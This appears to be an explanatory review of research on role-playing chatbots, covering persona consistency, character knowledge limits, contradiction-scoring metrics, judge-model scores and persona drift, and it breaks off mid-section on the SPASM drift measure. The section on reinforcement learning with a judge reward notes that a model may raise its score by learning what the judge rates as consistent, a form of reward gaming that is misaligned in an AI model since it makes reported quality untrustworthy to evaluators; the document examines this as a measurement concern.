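# Persona consistency and knowledge limits in role-playing chatbots, and how they are measured

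## What a role-playing chatbot is asked to do

A role-playing chatbot is a language model that speaks as a particular person instead of as its default helpful assistant. That person, whom researchers call the character or persona, can be a wizard from a novel, a historical figure, a shopkeeper in a video game or someone the user has invented. People talk to these characters for company and for fun, on popular services such as Character AI, Replika and AI Dungeon (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2024, *TIMECHARA*). *ArcANE* (2026), a benchmark of role-playing models, also lists video games and personal assistants as uses. A survey by Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), *From Persona to Personalization*, gives the example of Socrates as a private philosophy tutor. Peng and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation*, describe models that fill in surveys in place of real people. Medical teachers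 can also have students question a simulated patient. In most of these uses, a character can fail by knowing too much, as when a simulated patient volunteers the diagnosis that the student is supposed to work out.

The research began because chatbots of the 2010s, trained on film subtitles or Twitter, had no stable personality. Each had learned from many speakers and talked like an average of them. Zhang, Dinan and colleagues (2018) responded with the PersonaChat dataset, described in *Personalizing Dialogue Agents*. They paid online workers to write 1,155 short personas of at least five sentences each (one reads, in part, "I am an artist. I have four children. I recently got a cat"). Then they paired workers at random, gave each a persona to act and told them to get to know each other, which produced 10,907 conversations and 162,064 lines. Other workers reworded every persona to keep models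 from doing well merely by matching words. A liking for basketball, for example, might become an admiration for Michael Jordan. In one test, models had to pick the real next line of a conversation out of twenty candidates, and they did better when given the persona.

A few sentences contained everything there was to know about the artist with four children, so a model could contradict her description but could hardly know too much about her. A model playing a famous character can know things the character does not. *Large Language Models Meet Harry Potter* (2022) tested models on dialogue from the novels, including the zoo visit at which Harry has just talked to a snake and does not yet know that there is a wizarding world. None of the models replied as Harry would, and ChatGPT's Harry cheerfully admitted the conversation to a boy who bullies him. By 2023 researchers were building models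 to play Beethoven and Julius Caesar. *Character-LLM* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2023) used the name "character hallucination" for the fault of showing knowledge the character could not have, such as an ancient Roman being able to write Python.

### Giving a model a character

For any stretch of text, a language model computes how probable each possible next word (or piece of a word) is. It writes by picking one, adding it to the text and computing again. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, explain role-play using only this process. If the text opens with a description of a grumpy lighthouse keeper and some of his lines, the most plausible continuation is something he would say. A developer can therefore put a character in the text that the model continues or in the model's weights, the billions of numbers it uses to compute these probabilities.

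The simplest way to give a chatbot a role is with a line in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's first message. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, even one sentence affects behaviour and tone. For a full character, Anthropic's *Keep Claude in character* recommends a detailed personality and background, including quirks, and a list of likely situations with the expected response to each.

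Character-chat products turn this into a form, usually known as a character sheet or card. Storychat's *User Guide* describes one with fields for who the character is, the current situation, an opening message and some sample dialogue. It also has a "lorebook", whose entries reach the model only when a keyword turns up in the conversation. (The biography on the character's public profile page never reaches the model at all, however much care its author puts into it.)

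A character sheet is too short to hold a whole novel, so some systems search the source text at every turn and add the passages they find to the prompt. The prompt in *Mitigating Hallucination in Fictional Character Role-Play* (Sadeq, Xie and colleagues, 2024) contains the character's name, the story's title, a description, the scenes that best match the current question, and the dialogue so far. In the paper's tests, retrieving more than five passages could make the replies less accurate, perhaps because the extra passages were mostly irrelevant.

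Fine-tuning, which means further training on chosen examples, changes a model's weights. Shao and colleagues made a separate copy of a small model for each of nine characters and trained each copy on between 1,400 and 2,200 scenes from that character's life. *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on role-play data raised one model's score for knowledge of its fictional world from 1.90 to 38.10, while its general ability to carry out tasks fell significantly. Fine-tuned characters also transfer poorly to new roles, so Peng and Chen, like many recent researchers, work with prompts. These methods can be combined, and a commercial character may well use all of them.

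### What the model holds and the character does not

Researchers call the information in a model's prompt contextual knowledge, and what the model learned in training and stores in its weights parametric knowledge. Saying that a model "knows" something parametrically is shorthand. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) stresses that weights store statistical relationships and are not a database, though for some passages of the training text those relationships are strong enough for the model to reproduce the passage.

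*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) describes an experiment with Llama 3.1 70B, a model that Meta released for anyone to download. Given one short prompt, such as the opening line, the model wrote out a near-exact copy of all 304 pages of the first Harry Potter book. Suppose this model plays Harry at Christmas of his first year at Hogwarts, when he suspects Professor Snape of trying to steal whatever the three-headed dog is guarding. The model can recite the last chapters, which show that the thief is someone else. The same would hold for a character from any book the model was trained on. Shanahan and colleagues make the general point that a system that generates characters has at least the combined capacities of all the characters it can generate.

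Hiding names in the prompt tests how much a role-playing model relies on its weights when it also has a description to work from. Peng and Chen replaced the character's name with a placeholder and scored the replies on a five-point scale. GPT-4o's average score for fidelity to the character fell from 2.88 to 2.79, Gemini 2.0 Flash's fell by 0.02, and Llama 3.1 405B's did not fall. These effects are small, but the placeholder replaced only the character's own name, and an unnamed boy with friends called Ron and Hermione is easy to identify. Sadeq and colleagues measured the share of GPT-3.5's in-character claims that evidence supported, using questions designed to trip it up. The share was 72% with names in the prompt, 56% with the names hidden, 58% without the retrieved scenes, and 64% without the character description. These are old models, but in that experiment at least, the weights contributed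 about as much as the supplied text.

### The three demands

Three things can go wrong with a character, and they call for different tests.

The first demand is that what the character says be consistent with its description and its own earlier lines. This is difficult because a model does not begin with a complete character. Shanahan and colleagues compare it to a player of twenty questions who never picks an object and just gives answers that fit the previous ones. If a model playing the game this way is asked to reveal the object, regenerating its reply may produce a different one. Similarly, if a character sheet leaves out the name of a lighthouse keeper's sister, the model will make one up when someone asks, and later replies will match it only because the name is in the conversation record.

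The second demand is accuracy about the character's own life and world. The third is ignorance of anything the character could not know, such as a later century, another author's novel, the events of next year, or what happens behind a closed door. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) tests the last of these by checking whether characters in games and simulations use speech they could not have heard. *Memory-Driven Role-Playing* (2026) divides the task into four abilities (anchoring, recalling, bounding and enacting), which largely overlap with these demands.

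What a character knows depends on the point in the story. Harry can talk about his wife at thirty-seven but not at eleven, so Ahn and colleagues fix each character at one moment. This makes a sensible test possible, spares users spoilers, and lets them meet a character who does not know how things will end. The table lists five questions for Harry at Christmas of his first year. The second and third come from Ahn and colleagues' benchmark, and the last comes from Shao and colleagues, who wanted a chatbot playing an ancient Roman to be baffled by it.

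| Question to Harry | Right kind of reply | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Which house are you in? | Gryffindor, in the words of an eleven-year-old | Another house is a factual error; "I don't know" is over-refusal; Gryffindor now and Ravenclaw ten lines later is a loss of consistency |
| How did you become a Slytherin? | A correction: he is in Gryffindor | Explaining how it happened, which accepts a false premise |
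| Who is your wife? | Bewilderment, since he is eleven | Naming Ginny Weasley, a leak from the future |
| What did Dumbledore offer Professor McGonagall to eat while they waited in Privet Drive? | He has no idea; he was a baby, and had not yet arrived | "A sherbet lemon", a leak from a scene he missed |
| Can you write some Python code? | Confusion, possibly about snakes | Working code, a leak from outside his world |

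The Slytherin question is harder than it looks, because the Sorting Hat did consider Slytherin for Harry and he begged not to be put there. The best reply would use that. *FURINA* (2025), another benchmark, has a similar question, in which a user tells Harry how surprising it is that he was in Hufflepuff. The typical mistake is to thank the user rather than correct the mistake about his house. The prompt does not state Harry's house, so the model has to get Gryffindor from its weights, which also supply Ginny and the sherbet lemon.

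A chatbot playing Harry should not know about the sherbet lemon, because Harry was not present in that scene. Limiting it to the first book would not exclude this detail, which appears in the first chapter. Harry should know what a computer is, because his cousin had one in the house where they grew up, but he should not be able to program one in Python.

### Where the demands collide

Each demand is fairly easy to meet if the chatbot can ignore the others. It can avoid revealing anything its character should not know by never giving a substantive answer. If it can draw on the whole novel, it will get most facts right, including ones the character should not know.

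Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Staying In Character*, tested whether models keep to what a character knows, using 4,386 multiple-choice questions on eight novels. Each question offered four answers and a fifth option, that the character cannot say from its own knowledge. The fifth option was correct when the character could not know the fact. A model with no access to the text got 36.4% of the questions the character could answer right, and 38.2% of those it should decline. When the researchers let the model search the whole book, the first figure rose to 63.8% and the second fell to 10.0%. The search selects passages by their relevance to the question, regardless of whether the character was present. When the researchers removed the store of facts from a system of their own, it declined correctly 93.1% of the time but answered correctly only 10.8% of the time. Both scores are needed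 to judge a system, since a high score on one can hide failure on the other.

Holding a character strictly to its source can also weaken its voice. Sadeq and colleagues deleted from each reply everything that the retrieved scenes did not support. On a seven-point scale, human raters scored the edited replies higher for factuality (6.0, up from 4.9) but lower for informativeness (5.2, down from 5.8) and speaking style (4.3, down from 5.2).

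Consistency and ignorance can also conflict. Suppose that Harry names Ginny as his wife early in a conversation, though he cannot yet know he will marry her, and the user returns to it later. To stay consistent with his earlier lines, he now has to repeat the claim. If he denies it, he respects the limit on his knowledge but contradicts himself. No reply satisfies both demands, so a test that scores only one will pass a reply that fails the other.

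### Ignorance as a performance

In *Tell Me What You Don't Know*, Liu, An and colleagues (2025) give the example of a user who asks a chatbot playing Gandalf who murdered Harry Potter's parents. In their view, the ideal Gandalf replies that he has no idea what the user is talking about, even though the model can name the murderer. An ordinary hallucination test, which compares a model's statements with the facts and marks the false ones, would get this case backwards by passing a chatbot that names the murderer and faulting one that claims not to know.

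Shanahan and colleagues distinguish three reasons a chatbot may say something false: it is making something up, its weights encode wrong information, or it is playing a part that calls for the falsehood. They suggest telling these apart by regenerating the reply several times. Made-up answers vary between attempts, while errors in the weights produce much the same answer each time. A denial that the role calls for, such as Gandalf's, should also stay much the same. Regeneration will therefore probably not distinguish a model that withholds a fact to stay in character from one that never learned it, and a weak model with large gaps in its training data could appear to be good at role-play.

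*CHARM* (2026) has the model play William Shakespeare and first asks whether he knows Beth Harmon, the chess prodigy of *The Queen's Gambit*, then who taught her chess. The model may deny knowing her but still name a teacher. A wrong name, such as the president of the local chess club, is a guess. If the model correctly names the custodian, Mr Shaibel, that suggests it is using knowledge Shakespeare wouldn't have, but it could also be a lucky guess. *CHARM* therefore asks a further question outside the role to establish whether the model knew the answer.

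## Detecting contradictions between a character and its own words

To detect whether a character has contradicted itself, a program has to compare sentences. Language researchers already had a task of this kind, natural language inference, when the first persona datasets appeared. A classifier takes two sentences and labels the pair as entailment if the second follows from the first, contradiction if they cannot both be true, and neutral if the first neither implies the second nor rules it out. For example, "I have a brother and three sisters" entails "I have siblings", contradicts "I have a brother and four sisters", and is neutral towards "I drink espresso".

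In *Dialogue Natural Language Inference*, Welleck, Weston and colleagues (2018) applied natural language inference to personas. They assumed that every contradiction is between two sentences, either two of the character's lines or one line and one sentence of its description. They also counted as a contradiction any two lines that are unlikely to come from the same persona. For example, someone could be both a lawyer and a doctor, but a chatbot that gives its job as one and then the other is probably being inconsistent, so that pair counts.

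Dialogue NLI, a dataset with about 310,000 training pairs, takes its sentences from PersonaChat. Workers reduced each of PersonaChat's 10,832 persona sentences to a triple, such as (I, have pet, dog), and the researchers attached the same triples to lines of conversation that mentioned the same thing. They then used simple rules to label pairs of sentences. Two sentences with the same triple entail each other. Changing "short" to "tall", "like" to "dislike" or three sisters to four makes a contradiction, and a greeting is neutral towards everything. The best classifier trained on Dialogue NLI labelled 92% of a human-checked test set correctly. Training on conversation was essential, since another classifier got 90% right after training on Dialogue NLI, but one of the same design got only 47% after training on sentence pairs from image captions.

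Such a classifier can also prevent contradictions. Welleck and colleagues had a chatbot rank possible next lines, then lowered the rank of any line the classifier labeled as contradicting the persona. In a test on what characters have, such as pets, the share of top-ranked lines that contradicted the persona fell from 32.5% to 9.0%.

*Will I Sound Like Me?* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2020) ran three newer models on a test of the same type. Each model chose among 31 candidate lines: the true reply, ten that entailed the persona, ten neutral ones and ten contradictions. All three chose contradictions much more often than the true reply, but a model choosing at random would do so ten times as often. Stronger evidence comes from the perplexity of individual words, which is higher when the model gives a word a lower probability. Words that contradicted the persona had an average perplexity of 107, compared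 with 280 for the corresponding words in the true replies. For the persona "I am a blonde girl with short hair", "brown" had a much lower perplexity than "blonde". The persona description was in the model's input but affected its predictions less than the general patterns of English it had learned.

### Counting contradictions

To get from labelled pairs to a score, Lin, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Personalizing Dialogue Agents via Meta-Learning*, compared a reply u with each sentence p₁ to pₘ of the character's description. They counted +1 for an entailment, 0 for a neutral pair and −1 for a contradiction, and added up the results. The total is the C score:

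C(u) = NLI(u, p₁) + NLI(u, p₂) + … + NLI(u, pₘ)

A reply that contradicts the character's description can get a higher total than one that doesn't, even though the total is meant to measure consistency. A lighthouse keeper might have this description: "I keep a lighthouse. I have one sister. I dislike visitors. I play the fiddle. I drink my coffee black." If he says "I was just playing my fiddle", he confirms one sentence and leaves four open, for a score of 1. If he says "I play my fiddle up in the lighthouse over a black coffee, and both my sisters complain", he confirms three sentences and contradicts one, for a score of 3 − 1 = 2.

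Jun and Lee (2025), in *Exploring Persona Sentiment Sensitivity in Personalized Dialogue Generation*, give an example with the same totals and propose a second measure to go with the C score:

Contradiction ratio = 100 × contradictions ÷ (contradictions + entailments)

The keeper's short reply now gets 0% and his long one 25%, which puts them in the right order. Jun and Lee used both measures on some 58,000 conversations written by four small models. In some, both characters were described only in positive sentences, and in others only in negative ones. With three of the four models, the negative characters brought up their own traits more often than the positive ones, giving them higher C scores, and also got them wrong more often, giving them higher contradiction ratios. For Ministral 8B, the C scores were 0.778 for the negative characters and 0.595 for the positive ones, and the ratios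 were 9.9% and 5.8%.

The ratio excludes neutral pairs, which can give odd results. If the keeper talks about the weather all evening and mentions "my two sisters" once, he has one contradiction and no entailments, so the ratio is 100%. If nothing he says entails or contradicts his description, the ratio is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

Lin and colleagues found that human replies in PersonaChat had an average C score of only 0.33, or about one confirmed sentence of the description for every three replies, after subtracting contradictions. A model given the description scored 0.07. Since people bring up their personas so little, a very high C score may be a sign that a character is reciting its description.

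*EVAL4SIM* (Bao, Perez and colleagues, 2026) uses human conversation as its baseline and penalises a simulated character for departing from it in either direction. Its persona contradiction rate pairs every line of dialogue with every sentence of the character's description and gives the share of all pairs, including neutral ones, that the classifier labels as contradictions. Its self-contradiction rate compares each line with the speaker's previous five. Both rates count a contradiction only when the classifier is at least 70% confident, because a lower threshold flagged too many vague but harmless replies.

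In PersonaChat's human conversations, the persona contradiction rate was 0.6% and the self-contradiction rate was 1.7%. Bao and colleagues compared these with ten sets of artificial conversations, eight of them written by Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models of various sizes. The artificial characters contradicted their descriptions in 0.4% to 0.7% of pairs and themselves in 0.8% to 1.7%. By this measure, even small models contradict themselves no more than people do, at least in light, getting-to-know-you conversation.

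The larger difference was in how one turn followed from another. Among people, 79.6% of consecutive turns were neutral towards each other and 15.7% were entailments. In the artificial conversations, entailments made up between 21.7% and 45.8%. Neutral turns were still the majority in every set, but the speakers echoed and confirmed each other more often than people do. Eval4Sim combines the measures into a naturalness score:

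Naturalness = 0.6 × coherence + 0.2 × (1 − persona contradiction rate) + 0.2 × (1 − self-contradiction rate)

Coherence is the average score across pairs of consecutive turns, where an entailment counts as 1, a neutral pair as 0.5 and a contradiction as 0. The human conversations scored 0.729. One artificial set had the highest score, 0.828, and so ranked last for resemblance to people. Contradiction rates differ by less than one percentage point between sets, so they have little effect on the differences in coherence.

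The framework has two other parts. One uses a character's description as a search query and checks how easily it finds that character's conversation among up to a thousand others. The other, which Bao and colleagues call consistency, tests whether a program can tell from spelling patterns that two samples of text belong to the same character. The program did about as well as chance on the human conversations, so a score close to the human result is little evidence that a simulated character is consistent.

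### Three scores from a judge model

A classifier trained on short persona sentences is of limited use when the description is a page of biography or a psychiatric history. Many researchers now use a judge model to compare the description with what the character says. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses this method for three roles: a patient talking to a therapist, a student with a particular learning style, and a chat partner with a detailed life story. The researchers wanted simulated people that developers could use to train or test other chatbots. Simulated patients in particular tended to be "cured" within a few turns.

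The judge, Llama 3.1 70B, compares two pieces of text and returns J = 1 if they are consistent and J = 0 if they are not. Let P be the character's prompt and r₁ to r_T its lines, in order. The first score is the share of lines that fit the prompt:

Prompt-to-line = (1/T) × Σ J(P, rₜ), summed over t = 1 to T

The judge reads each line alone, without the rest of the conversation. For the second score it reads the conversation without the description and looks for clashes between the character's own lines:

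Line-to-line = (1/(T − 1)) × Σ min J(rᵢ, rₜ), summed over t = 2 to T, with the minimum taken over all earlier lines i

Because of the minimum, a line gets 0 if it clashes with even one earlier line. For the third score, the judge writes K multiple-choice questions about the description (five in the experiments), each with a correct answer aₖ. The character answers all of them after every line, and the score is the share of its answers bₜₖ that match:

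Q&A = (1/(T × K)) × Σ J(aₖ, bₜₖ), summed over all T lines and K questions

Suppose the lighthouse keeper speaks four lines. To keep the arithmetic short, he answers only two questions after each line: how he feels about visitors and how many sisters he has.

| The keeper's line | Fits the description? | Fits all his earlier lines? | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Visitors wear out my stairs." | 1 | – | 2 of 2 |
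| "My only sister, Ruth, writes every week." | 1 | 1 | 2 of 2 |
| "Edith, my only sister, never writes." | 1 | 0 | 1 of 2 |
| "My sister Ruth's letter came on Friday." | 1 | 0 | 1 of 2 |
| Score | 4/4 = 1.00 | 1/3 = 0.33 | 6/8 = 0.75 |

The description gives him one unnamed sister, so each line fits it and his prompt-to-line score is perfect. But Ruth and Edith cannot both be his only sister. The fourth line agrees with the second but still gets 0 because it contradicts the third. Any later line that named the sister would also lose a point, whichever name it used. In the last column, the model answers that he has two sisters because the conversation contains two names. It could equally have answered "one", since Abdulhai and colleagues leave the description in the prompt when they ask the questions. A model can therefore score perfectly by looking up the answers there, whatever its character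 has said.

A character can also contradict its description while staying consistent with its own earlier lines. In one of the paper's sample conversations, Ethan's description says that he grew up in Wisconsin and works on sustainability at a brewery. When his partner asks about his background, he says that he comes from the Pacific Northwest and works in search and rescue. He keeps to this story for the rest of the conversation, describing a hiker on a cliff and talking about his non-profit. The judge marked his first two lines as contradictions and passed the other three, which on their own could come from anyone who likes the outdoors. This gave him a prompt-to-line score of 0.6.

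Llama 3.1 8B, the model that the researchers went on to train, shows the same pattern in its average scores:

| Role | Prompt-to-line | Line-to-line | Q&A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat partner | 0.619 | 0.992 | 0.752 |
| Student | 0.824 | 0.800 | 0.867 |
| Patient | 0.657 | 0.681 | 0.779 |

As a chat partner, the model departed from its description in more than a third of its lines but almost never contradicted itself. In longer conversations, line-to-line scores could rise while prompt-to-line scores fell. Abdulhai and colleagues suspect that lines that misrepresent the character tend to agree with each other.

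Larger models did much better in two of the roles. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B scored between 0.946 and 0.989 on prompt-to-line consistency as students and chat partners, but only 0.639 and 0.459 as patients. Size alone clearly did not make the models portray a patient's illness consistently. All these models date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures don't show what the best current models can do.

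The scores depend on the judge, so the researchers also asked people to rate 75 lines for consistency. The paper gives two averages for how often the judge and the raters agreed, 80% in a table and 77% in the text. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement, is 0.552 in the table and 0.400 in the text. In both sets of figures, the judge agreed with the raters more than the raters agreed with one another. But on the Q&A score for chat partners, the judge and the raters agreed only 49.6% of the time.

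The sample conversations show some of the judge's errors. For one student, the judge was supposed to answer YES if a line contradicted the description. For three of the five lines, it wrote that the line fitted the student's learning style but still answered YES, so the student received a score of 0.4.

### Training on the score

Abdulhai and colleagues then used the judge to improve the characters through reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to make highly rewarded text more likely. The reward for each line was its prompt-to-line score. After training, the average score rose from 0.619 to 0.981 for the chat partner, from 0.824 to 0.994 for the student and from 0.657 to 0.904 for the patient. The researchers report in the abstract that the method cut inconsistency by over 55%. If inconsistency is one minus the score, the cuts are larger, at 95%, 97% and 72%.

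These figures come from the same measure the researchers used for training. A model can raise its score by playing its character better or by learning what kinds of sentences the judge rates as consistent. These are hard to tell apart when the same judge provides both the training reward and the final score. The final test used new conversations but existing personas, and the results for the trained models cover only prompt-to-line consistency. Line-to-line scores would have been a useful check, since the training didn't reward them directly.

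Song, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Persona Consistent Dialogues by Exploiting Natural Language Inference*, had faced the same problem with an older kind of chatbot. They used one inference classifier to reward the chatbot and measured its consistency with a different classifier and human ratings. It still beat the models they compared it with. Their reward for consistency was the classifier's highest confidence that the reply entailed some persona sentence, minus its highest confidence that the reply contradicted one. A reply unrelated to the persona therefore earned about zero, whereas prompt-to-line scoring gives the same reply the maximum score. Song and colleagues also rewarded replies that a second program could not distinguish from human ones, so that the chatbot could not succeed by stiffly reciting its persona.

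Human ratings provide some independent evidence for the newer result. Abdulhai and colleagues had people rate thirty lines from the trained models and report that the ratings support the improvement, but they give no separate figures. The trained model did about as well as the original on a general instruction-following test (win rates of 22.5% and 22.9%, respectively), so the training had not obviously damaged it.

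For the chat partner, ordinary fine-tuning on example conversations reached 0.980, practically the same as reinforcement learning. The examples came from Llama and two other models that had scored well above it in this role, so Llama may simply have picked up their safer manner. Another judge model rated the trained patient's conversations at 50% for coherence, 40% for adapting to the other speaker and 35% for informativeness. The paper doesn't report these ratings for the untrained patient, so it is unclear whether training caused the low scores.

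The improvement is probably partly real, especially for the patient, where ordinary fine-tuning made the score worse. But a score of 0.904 from the judge that supplied the training rewards is weaker evidence than the same score would be from a judge not used in training, on patients the model had not played before.

### Bland characters and changed minds

A character can score well by saying very little. "That's interesting, tell me more" contradicts no description, so a character who said only that would have perfect prompt-to-line and line-to-line scores. One of the paper's examples comes close to this. Anaís, a social work student from Chicago, has a long description that includes a tattoo, a taste for Pablo Neruda and a volunteer job helping immigrants. The judge gave her 1.0 for five lines in which she says five times, in slightly different words, that food brings people together, and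 twice thanks her partner for his interest in her story. Abdulhai and colleagues noticed that Llama's conversations were much more varied than Mistral's and scored lower, and they attribute the lower scores to the variety.

Rewarding characters for mentioning their traits replaces this problem with another. Jun and Lee, who also used GPT-4o as a judge, told it to deduct points for every persona sentence that a conversation failed to reflect. A character could therefore get full marks by mentioning all five facts about herself in a chat about the weather. Comparing characters with real people, as Eval4Sim does, avoids both extremes, but it requires a suitable collection of human conversations. PersonaChat, for example, shows how strangers talk for a few minutes while playing a persona, so it is not much help in deciding how often a depressed patient should mention his symptoms.

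Checking sentences in pairs can also miss contradictions among three or more sentences, a limit that Welleck and colleagues acknowledged from the start. If the keeper says that he was born in 1950, that his sister is older, and that she was born in 1955, the three statements cannot all be true, though no two of them conflict. A judge model that reads the whole conversation might detect this, but its line-to-line task is to list earlier lines that clash with the current one, and neither earlier line does so by itself.

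Finally, these scores cannot allow for people changing their minds. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats identity as fixed and may penalise justified shifts in tone or opinion. One of their examples is Henry, a construction manager who covers his feelings with jokes and thinks talking about them is a waste of time. He brushes off the therapist's first few questions, then admits he is afraid people will find out he is "not as put together as I pretend to be". The judge marked this line as inconsistent with his description, although a therapist would probably have considered it progress.

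## How a persona fades over a long conversation

The scores described so far are averages over a whole conversation, so a chatbot that stays in character for ten lines and breaks character for the next ten can score the same as one that breaks character in every second line. The first pattern is persona drift, the loss of persona consistency as a conversation grows longer. To detect it, researchers have to repeat the same test at several points in the conversation.

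Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, built an early test of this kind. They had two copies of one model talk to each other, each with its own system prompt. One copy might be told to reply in French and the other to use a very joyful tone. The copy playing the user opened with a random topic, such as celebrity culture, and the conversation ran for eight rounds, with one message from each copy per round. The researchers then went back to each round, replaced the user's message with a fixed probe question ("What do you do in London as a tourist?") and had the other copy answer again. A short program scored each answer from 0 to 1. For the French instruction, the score was a language detector's estimate of the probability that the answer was in French.

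Li and colleagues call the effect instruction drift because only some of the 100 system prompts described a character. Others set a language or an answer format, or gave the model facts to remember. In 200 conversations between random pairs of prompts, Llama 2 70B followed its instruction less and less over the eight rounds. GPT-3.5 did better, but its score still dropped by 10%. Llama also began to follow its partner's instruction, so the French speaker in the example would gradually become joyful. Both models are long out of date, but later researchers have kept the method of repeating a fixed question.

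### Attention to the system prompt

To write the next word, a language model gives each earlier word a weight that determines how much influence it has. Many components called attention heads do this in parallel, and the weights in each head add up to 1. Let π be the system prompt's share of that total. If the model spread its attention evenly, a 100-word prompt would get half of it once the conversation after the prompt reached 100 words, and a tenth at 900 words. The share would shrink with every new word, whether the user or the chatbot wrote it.

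Li and colleagues tracked one attention head of Llama 2 7B and found that the share of its attention on the system prompt stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply from one turn to the next. They explain this with a simplified mathematical model in which a word's internal representation is a direction in space. The words of the system prompt occupy a narrow cone of directions, and the words the model generates from them stay roughly inside it. Another speaker's words can point outside it, which widens the cone and leaves the prompt with a smaller part of it. If this is right, the other speaker's text weakens the prompt more than the length of the conversation does.

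These observations show only that attention to the prompt and obedience to it decline together, as the researchers acknowledge. They also come from different models, since the attention measurements used the 7B version of Llama 2 and the main drift test used the 70B version. A stronger test is to raise the attention and see whether the drift shrinks. Li and colleagues did this with a method called split-softmax, which changes the weights before the model uses them:

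New weight of a word in the system prompt = old weight × πᵏ ÷ π

New weight of any other word = old weight × (1 − πᵏ) ÷ (1 − π)

The weights still add up to 1, but the prompt's share rises from π to πᵏ, where k is a setting between 0 and 1. Smaller values of k make a bigger change. The further the share has fallen, the larger the factor by which it increases. With k = 0.5, a share of 0.25 becomes 0.5, so the prompt's weights double and all the others shrink by a third. A share of 0.04 becomes 0.2, five times as much.

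Split-softmax made Llama follow its instructions better but lowered its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. For the same drop in MMLU score, Llama followed instructions at least as well with split-softmax as when the system prompt was repeated before the user's messages. Split-softmax worked better in the early rounds and repetition in the later ones, where drift is worst. Repetition also works on models whose weights are secret, though it takes up space in the input.

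The experiment supports the attention explanation but doesn't prove it. Extra attention to the prompt could also make up for drift that has another cause, such as the model copying the style of the most recent messages.

### A hundred rounds

Eight rounds between two chatbots differ greatly from an evening's use of a character-chat app. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) used conversations of 102 rounds, longer than 99.99% of those in WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot conversations. The researchers wrote or collected all the user's messages beforehand, so every model received the same ones. They tested seven models: two sizes each of Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama-Nemotron, plus Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model played eight characters, including the vampire Lestat, the computer HAL 9000 and Gaston, the conceited hunter from *Beauty and the Beast*. For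 comparison, each model also went through the same conversations in its default role as an assistant.

There were two types of dialogue. In persona-directed dialogues, the user interviews the character with questions such as "What is your favorite book or author?" In goal-oriented dialogues, the user makes requests that real people have typed to chatbots, such as asking for a shortbread recipe or a plan for a four-day trip to Lyon.

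The researchers generated each dialogue in advance, because generating a new 102-round conversation for every test question would have cost too much. They cut each dialogue at ten evenly spaced points, after 0, 11, 22, 34, 45, 56, 68, 79, 90 and 102 rounds, and placed each of these beginnings before the same test questions. If HAL answers a question about his mission well after 0 rounds and badly after 102, the difference cannot come from the question, which is the same both times.

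A judge model also rated the replies in the dialogues from 1 to 5 on three criteria: knowledge of the character's background, style, and staying in character (not mentioning being a language model). All three ratings fell as the dialogues went on, with larger drops in the goal-oriented ones. The judge gave the same rating as a human rater 64% of the time and was within one point 94% of the time.

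Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that the character description had less effect on what the models wrote as a conversation went on, even though the models could still read all of it. The longest dialogue for each model had between 60,000 and 110,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the smallest context window, the maximum length of a model's input, was 131,000 tokens, so no conversation was long enough to push the description out.

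Over the dialogues, the models' in-character replies became more like their default assistant replies. The researchers looked for words and phrases that distinguished the two, such as "Magnificent" for Gaston and "As an AI" for the default assistant. The characters' words became rarer as the dialogues went on, and the assistant's became more common. After a full dialogue, the researchers found 41% fewer such differences. In one example, the model playing Lestat at first answers a question about causing pain with advice on pressure points. After 102 rounds it flatly refuses, which is better behaviour for a chatbot but out of character for Lestat.

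It is less clear whether goal-oriented dialogue does more lasting damage to a persona. When the researchers asked about the character's own life and expertise, the answers got worse after both types of dialogue, with no significant difference between them. Perhaps a question about the character's life is enough to restore a fading persona, while an unrelated request is not. But in personality interviews, the models moved closer to their default traits, particularly after goal-oriented dialogues, so those dialogues may have had some lasting effect.

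The test also doesn't show how much of the decline is due to length itself, because each beginning includes the model's own earlier replies, some of which may be out of character. Once Lestat has given three recipes in the voice of a helpful assistant, those are the most recent examples of how he talks, and the model tends to continue in that voice. Comparing these histories with equally long ones in which every reply is in character would separate the effect of length from the effect of earlier out-of-character replies.

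### Character against task

Playing a character made the models worse at following instructions. At the start of the dialogues, the default assistants did better than the characters on general tasks such as converting a decimal number to binary. In the interviews, the characters caught up as their personas faded. In the goal-oriented dialogues, the characters' answers improved at first and then got worse. The default assistants' answers also got worse in the later rounds.

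The evidence for this timing is weak. A judge model compared the answers to the general tasks, but its choices agreed only slightly with a human rater's (a kappa of 0.12), partly because both answers were often equally good. Another test, IFBench, uses a program instead of a judge to check precise demands, such as including at least four different coordinating conjunctions. The characters were less accurate than the default assistants in most rounds, but the changes over the dialogue were mostly not statistically significant. Overall, there is stronger evidence that the trade-off exists than that it gradually disappears.

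Larger models kept their characters better and lost less accuracy by playing them, but both problems remained significant even in Gemini 2.5 Flash. How much this matters depends on the use. Luz de Araujo and colleagues give the example of a Socratic tutor, which is supposed to ask questions and let the student find the answer. If the tutor fades into the default assistant, it will start giving the answers, and even if they are all correct, the student no longer has to work them out.

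### Questions outside the conversation

A researcher can interview a character separately instead of rating what it says in conversation. In *SPASM*, Luo and Laban (2026) ask the character three fixed questions: what values guide its decisions, how it copes with stress, and what motivates it at this stage of its life. The character answers them once before the conversation begins. Later, a separate copy of the model receives the same persona and the conversation so far, and answers them again. These answers never enter the conversation, so they cannot influence it.

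An embedding model then turns each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the drift at turn t is

Drift(t) = 1 − cos(E(A₀), E(Aₜ))

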